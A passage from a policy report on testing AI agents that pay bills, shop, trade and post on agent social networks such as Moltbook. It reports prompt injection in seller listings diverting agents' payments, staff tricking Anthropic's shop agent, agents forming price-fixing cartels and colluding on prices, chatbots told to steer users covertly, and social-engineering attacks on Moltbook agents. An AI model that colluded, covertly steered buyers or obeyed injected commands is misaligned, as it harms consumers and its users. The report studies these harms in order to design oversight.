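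The terms of a test should not depend on a particular payment protocol, because protocols are often replaced. A term such as "The agent may pay only these 40 companies" will still make sense if the firm changes protocol halfway through.

### A live test for an agent that pays bills

A hypothetical start-up wants its agents to read household bills and pay them from users' current accounts. It has no licence, so it applies to the FCA's ordinary sandbox for a restricted licence to initiate payments. The terms could look like this.

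| Term | Setting |
|---|---|
| Users and dates | 500 households, October to March |
| Permitted payees | 40 energy, water, broadband and phone companies |
| Spending caps | £200 a payment, £300 a month and £1,800 over the test for each household |
| Reimbursement | Full refund by the end of the next working day, plus any late fee |
| Financial cover | £900,000 in insurance or ring-fenced capital |
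| Logs | Every instruction, bill, proposed payment, check and result, kept for 13 months |
| Oversight | FCA has direct access to the logs; independent reviewers check 200 bills a month |

The start-up gets each company's account details from the company itself, never from a bill, so even if a forged gas bill fools the agent, the payment can go only to the real gas company. At set-up, each user approves a separate permission at the bank for every company, with its own limit. According to the Treasury's consultation, a new scheme for such recurring payments began operating this year. Ordinary software, separate from the AI model, enforces the monthly limit on total payments across all the permissions.

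Because these protections could hide the agent's mistakes, the logs must also record every payment the agent tried to make and the software refused. Security testers should send forged bills each month to 50 households that have agreed to receive them. If the agent tries to pay six of the 50 bills, it has a serious weakness even though nobody has lost any money.

In the last three months, another 50 households could let their agents pay people outside the list, such as a window cleaner or a music teacher. The user would approve the first payment to each new payee, and the usual caps would still apply. This group would show how the agents behave without the list's protection.

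If the agent departs from the user's instruction, the start-up should refund her first, whether or not the payment was legally authorised, and argue with the bank or its insurer later. It may refuse only if it has evidence that she is lying. The £900,000 of cover equals the most that the 500 households could lose in total under the caps. Most wrong payments would go to a real utility company, which could return them, so insurers should charge far less than they would for a product that can pay anyone.

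Keeping logs for 13 months matches the time a British customer usually has to report an unauthorised payment. The start-up should store the bills and the relevant instructions but not the rest of the inbox, so that the test doesn't create a large collection of private messages.

The written plan suspends the agents or stops new sign-ups in these cases:

- If any money reaches a payee outside the permitted list or the approved additions, all agents stop the same day.
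- If a payment exceeds a cap, all agents stop until someone outside the start-up has found the cause.
- If errors cost three or more households over £20 in one month, before refunds, sign-ups close and the agents need approval for every payment.
- If more than 1% of payments have incomplete logs, sign-ups close until the start-up has fixed the problem.
- If the agent tries to pay more than one of the month's 50 forged bills, the start-up may not add payees outside the list.

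During a suspension, every user should get a list of the bills due in the next two weeks and, if necessary, help with paying them.

### What this test would catch

The agent would almost certainly misread some bills in ordinary ways during the test. At four bills a month, 500 households would produce about 12,000 payments, so a fault that affects one payment in 1,000 would very likely appear several times, provided the errors are not concentrated in a few households. The test dates should
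 include winter because energy bills are higher then, and a cold month may reveal that a payment ceiling is too low. The agent would then fail to pay the bill, and the user might be charged a late fee because of a safeguard intended to protect her.

Organised fraud probably would not occur during the test, because 500 households whose agents can pay only utility companies are too small a target. Paid testers may not think of the trick that criminals would use against a million users. The test also cannot show what would happen if several firms used the same AI model and a faulty update made all their agents pay twice on the same morning.

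Reviewers would notice most wrong payments by comparing the bill with the amount paid. They would find it harder to notice a genuine bill that is too high. For example, the energy company might estimate a user's meter reading and charge her for gas she never used. She might have noticed this before she had an agent, but the agent pays the amount billed, the logs match, and nobody complains. To look for this problem, the start-up could ask users for monthly meter readings and compare how often they challenge bills with how often similar households without agents do. Only a live test could show whether users stop checking their bills when an agent pays them.

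The regulator would be well placed to act before a wider launch, because the start-up has no right to operate beyond the test, the caps do not depend on its cooperation, and the triggers are hard to dispute. An established bank testing the same product under AI Live Testing could leave the programme and continue with the product, as long as it complied with the ordinary rules.

The safeguards are much less certain to last. Users will ask for agents that can pay anyone, and participants at Clifford Chance's round table warned that fixed instructions could make agents too limited to be useful. The start-up will have a commercial reason to drop the list of 40 companies soon after it gets a full licence. The results from 500 households would then provide very little evidence about the product on sale. The FCA could make the list a condition of the licence and require a second test, with new payees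 and a larger group, before removing that condition.

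## Testing agents that shop and trade

An agent can pay the right seller the agreed amount and still make a bad purchase, because the mistake happens earlier, while it searches, compares and bargains. Its user rarely sees the offers it passed over. A test with a few dozen people or a few hundred purchases could reveal most of these harms if it measured prices instead of relying on complaints. Price increases across a whole market are harder to detect because they depend on which agents competing sellers use. Regulators can seldom require such tests, since a shopping agent rarely needs permission to launch.

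### What can go wrong before the payment

Suppose a user asks her agent for a coffee machine for under £100. The agent may first ask what she cares about. It then searches one or more shops, reads the listings and perhaps writes to sellers, whose own agents may answer and haggle. Finally it picks an offer. Four kinds of harm can arise on the way:

- Sellers can manipulate the agent, for example with a fake award or with text in a listing that the agent takes for an instruction.
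- A user with a weaker agent can get a worse deal than a user with a stronger one.
- The platform can steer her towards whichever seller pays it.
- Prices can drift up when sellers' agents set them, because each agent learns that its rivals will go along with a high price.

All four look like an ordinary purchase from where she sits. She has a coffee machine, and it works.

### Sellers' influence on agents

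The best-known experiment is *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulation by Microsoft researchers in which agents for 100 customers bought from agents for 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes or building services, plus extras such as parking, and a purchase counted as a success only if everything matched. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, some models came close to the best possible result. Agents that had to search for themselves did worse, especially with longer lists of results. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

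Every model also favoured the first offer to arrive. Agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and seldom took the third. An agent choosing fairly among three equal offers would take the first about a third of the time, so 30 purchases would usually be enough to detect a rate of 60%. Sellers might respond to this bias by spending money on faster replies instead of better products, but this could not happen in the simulation because its businesses could not learn from past sales.

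Some of the simulated businesses lied about awards, invented reviews or hid commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but hidden commands often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and some smaller models. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rankings are outdated, but a regulator could try the same tricks on any new agent.

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) used price to measure how strongly a sales pitch sways a model's choice. They showed a model two matched products, added a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. The price increase is the sentence's hidden price. At equal prices, six kinds of sentence looked equally strong because each won at least 95% of the time, but their hidden prices ranged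 from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest kind, a coffee machine priced at about £121 would still win half the sales against a matched £100 machine.

The full audit took 113,472 trials, but testing a single sentence took only 1,152. A high figure does not prove that the agent was fooled, because a true claim about popularity is also useful information. Several of the models were already old by the time of the audit, and these numbers can change quickly. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the benefit to a product of appearing in the top row of a results page almost doubled between August and September 2025. An instruction to ignore position and put price first reduced the effect of an "overall pick" badge by 87%.

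Simulated sellers use only the tricks that researchers give them, and people are more inventive. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small office shop for about a month, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models with better tools and made the shopkeeper research prices before quoting them. After that, it rarely lost money over a week, but it was still ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which US law forbids, until an employee stepped in.

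Anthropic had also added an AI manager to control discounts. It approved requests for leniency toward customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and Anthropic noted that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots. Tests in which one AI system oversees another, like those planned in Hong Kong, could have the same problem. Staff eventually got bored of tricking the shop, so Anthropic handed it to reporters at the Wall Street Journal, who found new ways to get things for free. Regulators who pay people to attack an agent should therefore replace them regularly.

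### Worse deals for people with weaker agents

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude buy and sell their belongings for a week. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and the agents then haggled without human help. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

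Anthropic secretly ran four versions of the market in parallel, only one of which led to real exchanges. In two versions, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than a tenth of it. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

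People did not notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that would often occur by chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices, so users could not make up for a weaker agent that way.

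The participants were colleagues trading small things in good faith, and Anthropic was testing its own products. The gap between agents could well be larger in real markets, which are less friendly. The experiment is still the best model for a regulator, because 69 people were enough to find a harm that none of them would have reported. Someone who sells a bike once has no other price to compare, but Anthropic sold the same items several times with different agents.

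The price an agent pays can depend on its budget as well as its skill. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that in simulated bargaining, agents with generous budgets tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below the budget. A user who honestly says she could pay £200 may therefore pay more than one who says £100. Testing the same agent with each budget on the same item would show this within a few dozen purchases.

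### Steering by the platform

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether 2,012 people could be steered toward sponsored books. Each participant chose an e-book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How the sponsored books were promoted | Participants who chose one |
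|---|---|
| Near the top of ordinary search results | 22.4% |
| First in the chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

The chatbot's words had far more effect than the order of its list, so a regulator who checked only rankings would miss most of the effect. The labels made no statistically significant difference. When the chatbot openly tried to persuade people, 22% noticed any bias, compared with 15% when it hid its aim.

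The experiment showed that the chatbot influenced what people chose, but not that it left them worse off. The sponsored books were picked at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, and people who had been persuaded were about as likely as others to keep their book instead of taking a dollar. The same influence would cost buyers money in a shop where the worst product pays the highest commission. A regulator would need only about 25 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect this large. But it would also need a version of the chatbot without the steering for comparison, and only the platform can provide one.

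A platform can also steer users through the questions its agent asks, without tampering with the recommendations. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) demonstrates this in a synthetic test. If the sponsored laptop has a long battery life, the agent asks about battery life and never about weight. The user answers truthfully, the agent follows her answer, and she ends up with a heavy laptop she would not otherwise have chosen. Inspectors would find nothing wrong with the final choice, so a test has to log the agent's questions too.

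### Prices that rise together

The harms so far affect one purchase at a time. Prices set by competing sellers' agents are different, and a test with one seller would probably show nothing. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets in which four sellers set prices 200 times without being able to communicate. Each used a cheap model from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or DeepSeek, and Lee ran 11 combinations 20 times each. A unit cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would lead to a price of 1.33, and four sellers acting as one monopolist would charge 2.05. Lee measured collusion by profit:

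collusion = (actual profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Markets with only Claude agents reached 79% on this measure, Gemini markets 72% and DeepSeek markets 24%. GPT markets scored no higher than zero because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level, which drove away so many customers that the sellers gained nothing.

Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini opened with high prices and the others followed. Gemini then earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. An authority that pursued the most profitable seller would therefore often miss the one that first set high prices.

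How a seller sets up its agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents kept prices high when they saw the full history of rivals' prices and set a new price every round. Agents that worked from summaries and updated less often moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. The main comparison changed several features at once, so it does not show that hiding rivals' prices would be enough to bring prices down. Still, the results mean that a regulator who inspects only the model and its instructions could approve an agent that raises prices.

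These markets are stylised, but Lee cites some evidence from a real one. In research on German petrol stations, margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software and did not rise when only one did. Although the software was older than today's AI agents, a sandbox that admitted one station at a time would have missed the rise in margins.

Agents that can write to each other sometimes fix prices openly. The start-up Andon Labs tests models by having them run simulated vending businesses, which in *Vending-Bench 2* lasts a simulated year, according to Epoch AI. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of another business simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 also joined such schemes and then broke 11 truces, compared with two for OpenAI's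 model and one for Kimi. At one point Opus 5 identified price-fixing as a possible violation of US competition law, but it later moved towards similar deals. Open agreements like these are easy to find because the agents leave messages.

### The law after the sale

Consumer law already forbids much of this. British traders may not mislead consumers, and since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to fine them up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court. EU law requires search services to disclose paid rankings, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices. A sandbox has little to waive here, and it should not waive bans on deceiving customers.

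The rules leave gaps. If Salvi and colleagues' result holds elsewhere, a platform could label every sponsored product, comply with the law and still steer almost as many people to those products as before. Competition law generally prohibits agreements between rivals, so it covers the cartels in Andon Labs' simulations much better than the price rises without communication in Lee's.

British and European consumers can usually cancel an online purchase from a business within 14 days, but they have no such right when they buy from a private seller. Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues warn in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that people in the US who contest an agent's purchase may lack the usual dispute rights.

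### Whether shops must let agents in

Amazon sued the start-up Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon argued that the agent accessed its site without permission and disguised itself as a person using an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same access as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, reasoning that a customer's permission is not the same as Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. eBay has also changed its user agreement to ban agents that place orders without human review, unless they have eBay's permission.

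Shops have a fair reason to block agents, because they have to deal with the fraud and returns that agents cause, but they also have a commercial one, because they earn money from advertisements that an agent may ignore. A regulator cannot settle this with a waiver, because the obstacle is the shop's own terms. In a test, an agent may therefore pay too much because the cheapest shop blocks it. The firm should report which shops block its agent, so that nobody mistakes the lack of access for poor judgement.

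### How fast these agents spread

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for its Muse agent in a month and a half, CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. That is over 200,000 people a day. At that rate, the 10,000 places in the last stage of the grocery test described earlier would fill in about an hour, and more than 20 million people would sign up in the at least 14 weeks the FCA needs to prepare a test. The figure counts accounts rather than purchases, so it is only weak evidence of how much Muse buys.

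OpenAI launched its Dots agents in September and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month. Fortune reported in December that the agents can browse, send emails and buy things through any accounts the user connects.

Start-ups usually begin smaller, but they can change what they do just as quickly. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that Andon Labs, which ran the office shop with Anthropic, went from a vending machine to AI-run stores and cafes within a year. Testing the vending machine would have revealed little about the cafes.

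### A test that several firms join

These products are often on sale before a regulator could admit them to a sandbox, so testing several at once while they are in use makes more sense. A hypothetical three-part test could cover six shopping platforms for six months.

The first test is matched purchases. A person and all six agents get the same request at the same hour, such as a waterproof jacket in a child's size for under £40. Reviewers who do not know who bought each item check whether it fits the request, and the regulator compares prices including delivery. Suppose the gap between an agent's price and a person's typically varies by 15 percentage points from one request to the next. An 80% chance of detecting an average overpayment of d% then requires about (2.8 × 15 ÷ d)² requests, which is about 110 for an overpayment of 4% and 1,760 for 1%. At £40 a purchase, 110 requests to six agents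 and a person would cost about £31,000 before returns. With six platforms, there is up to a one in four chance that at least one appears to overpay by chance, so the regulator should repeat the test before accusing anyone.

Test shoppers do the second part. They open pairs of accounts that differ in one respect and see whether the results differ too.

| What the testers vary | What a gap would reveal |
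|---|---|
| Stated budget, £100 or £200 | The agent stops bargaining once it can afford the item |
| Free or paid version of the agent | Worse deals for people with the cheaper version |
| Which of two equal offers arrives first | A bias towards fast sellers |
| A "bestseller" line, at rising prices | How much extra the agent will pay for a claim |
| Which product pays the platform | Steering |

Testers should use the same apps as the public. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) points out that most earlier research used developer interfaces and questions written by researchers. The test in the last row needs the platform's help, because the platform has to let the regulator choose at random which products count as sponsored. Planted listings should belong to the regulator, so that no real customer buys from a fake seller.

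The third part is price monitoring. The regulator records daily prices for a few thousand products, which sellers use pricing agents, which model each agent runs on, and what information it receives. It then compares how prices change after agents are introduced for products where every seller uses one and products where only one seller does. Some sellers could also agree to hide rivals' prices from their agents in randomly chosen weeks. Sellers should send all this data only to the regulator, because sharing prices with competitors for the test might itself break competition law.

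The regulator could close an unlicensed payment firm but not a platform that did badly in the test. Its main sanction would be to publish each firm's results by name, and the firms should agree to that before the first purchase. Shopping agents are easier to supervise than payment agents in one respect, because test shoppers can go back after every model update, long after the test has ended, and check whether a fix has lasted.

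### Who could require it

British and EU consumer authorities can already make test purchases without a firm's consent, which covers most of the first two parts. The FTC can order companies to answer questions about their business, including how they set prices, but that is not the same as ordering a test. Under a 2024 British law, the CMA can require a company to carry out a test if it has designated the company as having strategic market status. Only firms with a turnover above £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide can be designated, so no start-up would qualify.

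A new law could extend this power to smaller platforms. Until then, start-ups would have to volunteer, and access to shops may be the strongest incentive to offer them. Large shops could agree to admit any agent that had passed the shared test, which would also address their worries about fraud. The regulator should set the pass mark, because Amazon has its own shopping assistant and would benefit if rivals failed.

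## Testing social platforms for agents

A social platform for agents can harm people even if the agents never spend money. An agent might repeat something its owner told it in confidence, or follow instructions in a stranger's post. The best-documented platform of this kind is Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026 and had a serious security failure within four days. An ordinary security review would have found that failure before launch. Scams also appeared on Moltbook, but they depended on strangers being free to join, so a small test with selected members would probably have missed them.

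### Moltbook's first six weeks

Matt Schlicht, a technologist, launched Moltbook on 28 January (Lichtenberg, *Meet Matt Schlicht, the man behind AI's latest Pandora's box*, 2026). Agents post in themed forums, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit, and people are supposed only to read. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets an AI model read files and carry out commands on its owner's computer. The owner writes instructions describing the agent's personality and interests, and the software activates the agent at intervals to check the site.

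More than 10,000 agents were chatting on Moltbook after two days, according to The Star's *A social network for AI bots only. No humans allowed* (2026). *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) puts registrations at over 150,000 after three days. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reports that five days after Schlicht began work on the site, it claimed 1.5 million.

Registrations were a poor measure of growth. *Hacking Moltbook*, the security firm Wiz's account of its own investigation, reports that about 17,000 people owned all 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each, and that anyone could register millions more with a simple program. Li found posts or comments from only 55,932 agents in the first 14 days, under 4% of the number registered. A regulator should count owners rather than registrations, although 17,000 owners in four days is still very fast growth.

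Schlicht had AI write Moltbook's code. Within minutes of looking, Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's main database. It contained the keys that control the agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included credentials for other services. An outsider with the keys could post as any agent. A second researcher found the flaw independently, and 404 Media, a technology news site, reported it.

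Wiz contacted Schlicht at 21:48 UTC on 31 January. The first fix, less than two hours later, protected the most sensitive records, but outsiders could still edit posts. After three more rounds of fixes, the database was secure by 01:00 on 1 February. Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours, and owners had to reconnect their agents.

Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March, 41 days after launch. It hired the founders and did not disclose the price, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). The old terms of use made each AI agent responsible for its own posts, so in practice no one was accountable. The new terms make owners fully responsible and set a minimum age of 13, DigitalToday reported.

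Moltbook is still running. In June it counted about 2.9 million registered agents but had verified the owners of only 206,839. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) draws on 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments collected up to the end of July. The October revision of De Marzo, Marin and Garcia's *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) gives about 185,000 active agents, which is a more useful measure of the platform's size than either of Moltbook's own totals.

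### What the agents posted

In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from the first 17 days and classed 18.28% as harmful. Most of these were classed as manipulative, for example because they played on fear or demanded obedience, but the firm warned that this category might be too broad. The 3,378 posts classed as malicious (1.48% of all posts) are firmer evidence because a security specialist reviewed them. They included scams, requests for credentials, and advice to install untrusted software or send data through a stranger's server.

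A few people seem to have caused much of the trouble. On 31 January, two accounts that probably belonged to one person published 7,179 hostile or deceptive posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. The total is equivalent to about a sixth of all the posts that 10a Labs classed as harmful. The most common malicious post, a trading scam, came from two accounts. Links to cryptocurrency scams came from 112 accounts, but the published percentage implies only about 112 posts, or one per account. This pattern is at least as likely to reflect one scammer with many disposable accounts as 112 separate scammers.

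Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found language that could prompt action in 18.4% of 39,026 posts. They counted any post with a word such as "use" or "should", so a recommendation to read a poem could qualify. Their figure therefore measures something different from the 10a Labs figure and does not confirm it. They also found that other agents were more likely to reply with a warning when a post contained instructions. Agents may therefore offer one another some protection, although the study identified warnings by keyword too.

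Social engineering, which means talking the target into something, was much more common than prompt injection, in which text is disguised as a command to the AI model. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and classed 31.9% of attacks as social engineering and only 3.7% as prompt injection. Hostile posts drew six times as much engagement as normal ones. But engagement does not show that anyone was persuaded, especially on a site where Li found that four accounts once wrote 32% of all comments.

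The main gap in this research is that nobody knows how many agents obeyed the instructions they read. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent was compromised, and Manik and Wang had no data on whether agents complied.

### People behind the agents

Newspapers reported that Moltbook's agents had founded a religion and declared hostility to humanity. Gal Nagli of Wiz described the site as "largely humans operating fleets of bots" (Fortune, 2026). Li tried to measure how much humans were involved.

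Li used the timing of posts to judge whether agents were acting autonomously. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, while one that posts when a person tells it to will do so at irregular times. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give more than 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li treated as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which he treated as a sign of human influence. The rest were unclear. None of six widely reported phenomena began with a clearly autonomous agent.

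The shutdown let Li check the method. In the first six hours after the site returned, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing. But owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, so agents with attentive owners would have returned first, whether or not a person wrote their posts. Li also acknowledged that an agent can post irregularly for other reasons, such as technical problems on the computer that runs it. Li's evidence that people started the famous stories is fairly good, but his 54.8% is probably a poor estimate of how many agents were controlled by a person.

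Malicious instructions can do the same damage whether people or agents write them, but the source affects which remedy will work best. If people write most of them, limiting how many accounts one person can run will help more than changing the AI model.

Owners also influence how their agents' output changes over time. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, analysed 30,076 regularly active agents and found that their output became more repetitive and slightly more alike over the weeks. A minority stayed original. Drawing on interviews with 11 owners and a survey of 53, the researchers linked this originality to owners who supplied unusual material and stepped in when posts became stale. Eight of the 11 interviewees worked in technology-related fields. A test that recruits only such enthusiasts, or lasts only a fortnight, could give a misleading picture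 of how ordinary people's agents behave after six months.

### Newer platforms

iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports 77,508 active agents on 23 October 2026, by the company's own count. Owners had brought only 152 of them from outside, and the rest were created on iLands itself. That should make them easier to supervise than Moltbook's agents, since one company can change how nearly all of them work. On the other hand, 5,210 iLands agents had acted on the social network X, where the people they deal with may never have heard of iLands.

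The forum 1F916 is at the other extreme. It has no logins or accounts and identifies each agent only by a cryptographic key, according to the site's introduction as quoted by the writer Howard Rheingold (2026). Such a site has no owners' email addresses to leak, but it also has no way to notify owners when something goes wrong, and a regulator could not count the owners.

### What a sandbox would have caught

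The FCA does not regulate social networks, but its timetable gives an idea of how long a sandbox takes. If Schlicht had applied to a similar scheme on launch day, the first sift and the panel's decision would have taken at least ten weeks, and Moltbook belonged to Meta after six. A six-month test could have started in May or June, by which time agents had written millions of posts and comments, and would have ended in November or December.

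Such a delay protects people only if the platform has to stay closed in the meantime. The table is based on the assumptions that the platform had to stay closed and that the test had 300 owners with one agent each.

| Harm | Occurs in the test? | Somebody notices? | Action before wider launch? | Fix lasts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed database | Yes, even with one user | Yes, if anyone checks security | Likely, since repairs took hours | Only with new checks after updates |
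| Floods of posts | Unlikely, but the missing limit is visible | Yes, in a security review | Likely, a limit is simple | Yes, while the limit stays |
| One person posing as several agents | Probably | If the firm compares accounts | Likely | Uncertain |
| Agents revealing private information | Probably | Only if someone looks for it | Possible | Uncertain, as models change |
| Scams by strangers | Unlikely | Yes, posts are public | Only if testers imitate scammers | Unlikely, as scams change |
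| Agents obeying harmful posts | Only if testers write some | Only if testers track the result | Possible | Uncertain, as models change |

A competent security reviewer could have found the causes of the first two harms before any agent joined, without a sandbox. The database was open to everyone from the start, and nothing limited how many agents a person could register or how quickly those agents could post. A sandbox would have caught both problems only because it would have included a security review, as some of the FCA's early tests did.

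Scams are much harder to catch, because a test's entry rules keep scammers out. If each of those 112 accounts had belonged to a different person, they would have made up about one in 350 accounts in the 10a Labs sample. Even a random draw of 300 accounts would then have had a 43% chance of including none of them, and a sandbox's identity checks would raise that chance. Harms that depend on the number of pairs of agents would also be rarer in the test.

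A sandbox would be most useful for finding out whether agents do what strangers tell them. With the owners' consent, testers could publish posts asking agents to visit a harmless web page and count how many did. If none of 300 agents visited, the true rate for that wording would probably be below 1%. Testers could repeat this with flattery, false authority or a promised reward. To look for leaks, they could give each agent an invented secret, such as a false allergy, and search the agent's posts and messages for it. No study of Moltbook could run either test, because the researchers only watched what was public.

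### The laws that applied

No major European or American law required Schlicht to ask permission before opening Moltbook.

| Law | Permission needed to launch? | Main duties for a new site | Duties that depend on size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | No | Keep personal data secure; report risky breaches, normally within 72 hours | Few |
| EU Digital Services Act | No | Let people report illegal content, and deal with the reports | Small firms escape many duties; the heaviest start at 45 million monthly users |
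| UK Online Safety Act | No | Assess the risk of illegal content within three months of starting | Extra duties for the largest services |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | No | Do not deceive users or treat them unfairly, including over data security | None |

Data protection law comes closest to requiring permission. A firm whose plans pose a high risk to people must first assess that risk, and must consult the data protection authority if it cannot reduce the risk. The authority then has eight weeks to reply, or up to 14 in complex cases. But the firm makes the assessment itself, so it will not report an exposed database that it doesn't know about.

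The European laws may not have applied at first. Each requires some link to the EU or the UK, such as a service aimed at people there, and a Californian site with 17,000 agent owners worldwide could have argued that it had none. The link is clearer now that the site belongs to Meta, which has large businesses in both places.

A platform's duties under the Digital Services Act depend mostly on its size. A platform with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million is exempt from many of the Act's rules for online platforms, though it must still handle reports of illegal content. The strictest duties start at 45 million users, defined as people or organisations. Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would therefore have added little to its total, although its human readers would count.

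The Online Safety Act has no general exemption for small sites, and it treats what a user posts through software as the user's own content. Its timing is a problem, because if the Act applied from the platform's first day, the risk assessment was not due until late April, seven weeks after the platform's sale to Meta.

In the US, the FTC can act against a company that breaks its privacy promises or takes unreasonable risks with people's data. It usually acts after a violation has occurred, and it normally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban on unfair and deceptive practices. This does little to deter someone who builds a site in a few days and does not expect it to become famous.

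### Alternatives to a sandbox

A platform could run a closed trial before its public launch, most cheaply with simulated users. The Chinese news site Huxiu's article *AI替主人社交一个月，当了147次红娘* (2026) describes simulated towns run by the company Emergence AI. A town of Claude agents had no crimes or deaths, while one that mixed several models had 352 crimes and three survivors. This is a good reason to test agents together. But Huxiu also cites a review of 576 social simulations, in which 65.2% of the models could identify what the researchers were looking for. When researchers reran some of the simulations, the group behaviour disappeared or reversed.

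Closed trials with real people are more convincing. In June, 239 residents of a temporary community in California each had an agent for four weeks. The agents recommended 572 introductions to people their owners might like to meet, and both sides accepted 147 of them. According to Huxiu, one account played several characters on the agents' forum, agents made up details in their profiles, and there was a dispute about packaging forum discussions for sale. A trial with a few hundred people can therefore reveal problems of identity and truthfulness, even though these participants had little reason to cheat.

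Minimum security rules would have done more than either kind of trial to prevent Moltbook's worst failure. A site could open without approval, but only if it kept private data closed to outsiders, limited registration and posting, and could disable a stolen key. Many hobbyists would never hear of these rules, but the tools that write and publish websites could switch on the protections by default, as Wiz sensibly suggests. A regulator could then deal with a few dozen toolmakers instead of thousands of site owners.

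Duties that start at a certain number of users make more sense for moderating scams than for preventing security flaws. A forum with 50 members rarely needs a team to look for fraud. Moltbook passed 10,000 owners within its first four days, so a security duty starting at that number would have taken effect at about the time Wiz found the open database. A threshold based on owners would also need a second test, based on activity, to cover sites such as 1F916, which do not record owners.

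Incident reporting requires nothing of a site until something goes wrong. Data protection law already covers leaks of personal data, but it may not cover a post that makes a thousand agents install the same harmful program. A rule could require platforms to report such an event within 72 hours and warn the agents' owners at once. This would only work if the platform noticed the event, and Moltbook learned of its own flaw from outsiders. Sites should therefore also be required to publish a contact address for security researchers and reply to them quickly.

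### The case for leaving small sites alone

Schlicht and an AI assistant had Moltbook working within days. If he had needed a regulator's approval, he would probably not have bothered, and a large company with lawyers would have built the first network for agents. Researchers would also have learned less. They could study Moltbook closely because it was open to everyone, whereas firms in sandboxes have published very little about what went wrong.

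The known damage was also modest. The studies document attempts to cheat and manipulate agents, but no emptied bank account or hijacked computer. Wiz and Schlicht secured the database in just over three hours without any regulator's help. Many of the agents' owners were enthusiasts who had chosen to try something strange. Social platforms for agents would also be hard to define in law, since any comment section that bots can reach is arguably one.

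These are good arguments against compulsory sandboxes or licences for new sites, but weaker ones against basic security rules. The absence of recorded losses is weak evidence of safety because nobody measured whether agents obeyed malicious posts. People whose details appeared in an agent's private messages had not chosen to take part. A small site may also grow before it can fix its mistakes.

The rules for a new site should depend on what it stores and what its agents can do. A forum that stores no personal data and whose agents can only write text could open with almost no formalities. If a site's agents can run commands on their owners' computers, or if the site stores the keys that control the agents, an independent reviewer should check its security before it opens to the public.

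## Ending a test and supervising growth afterwards

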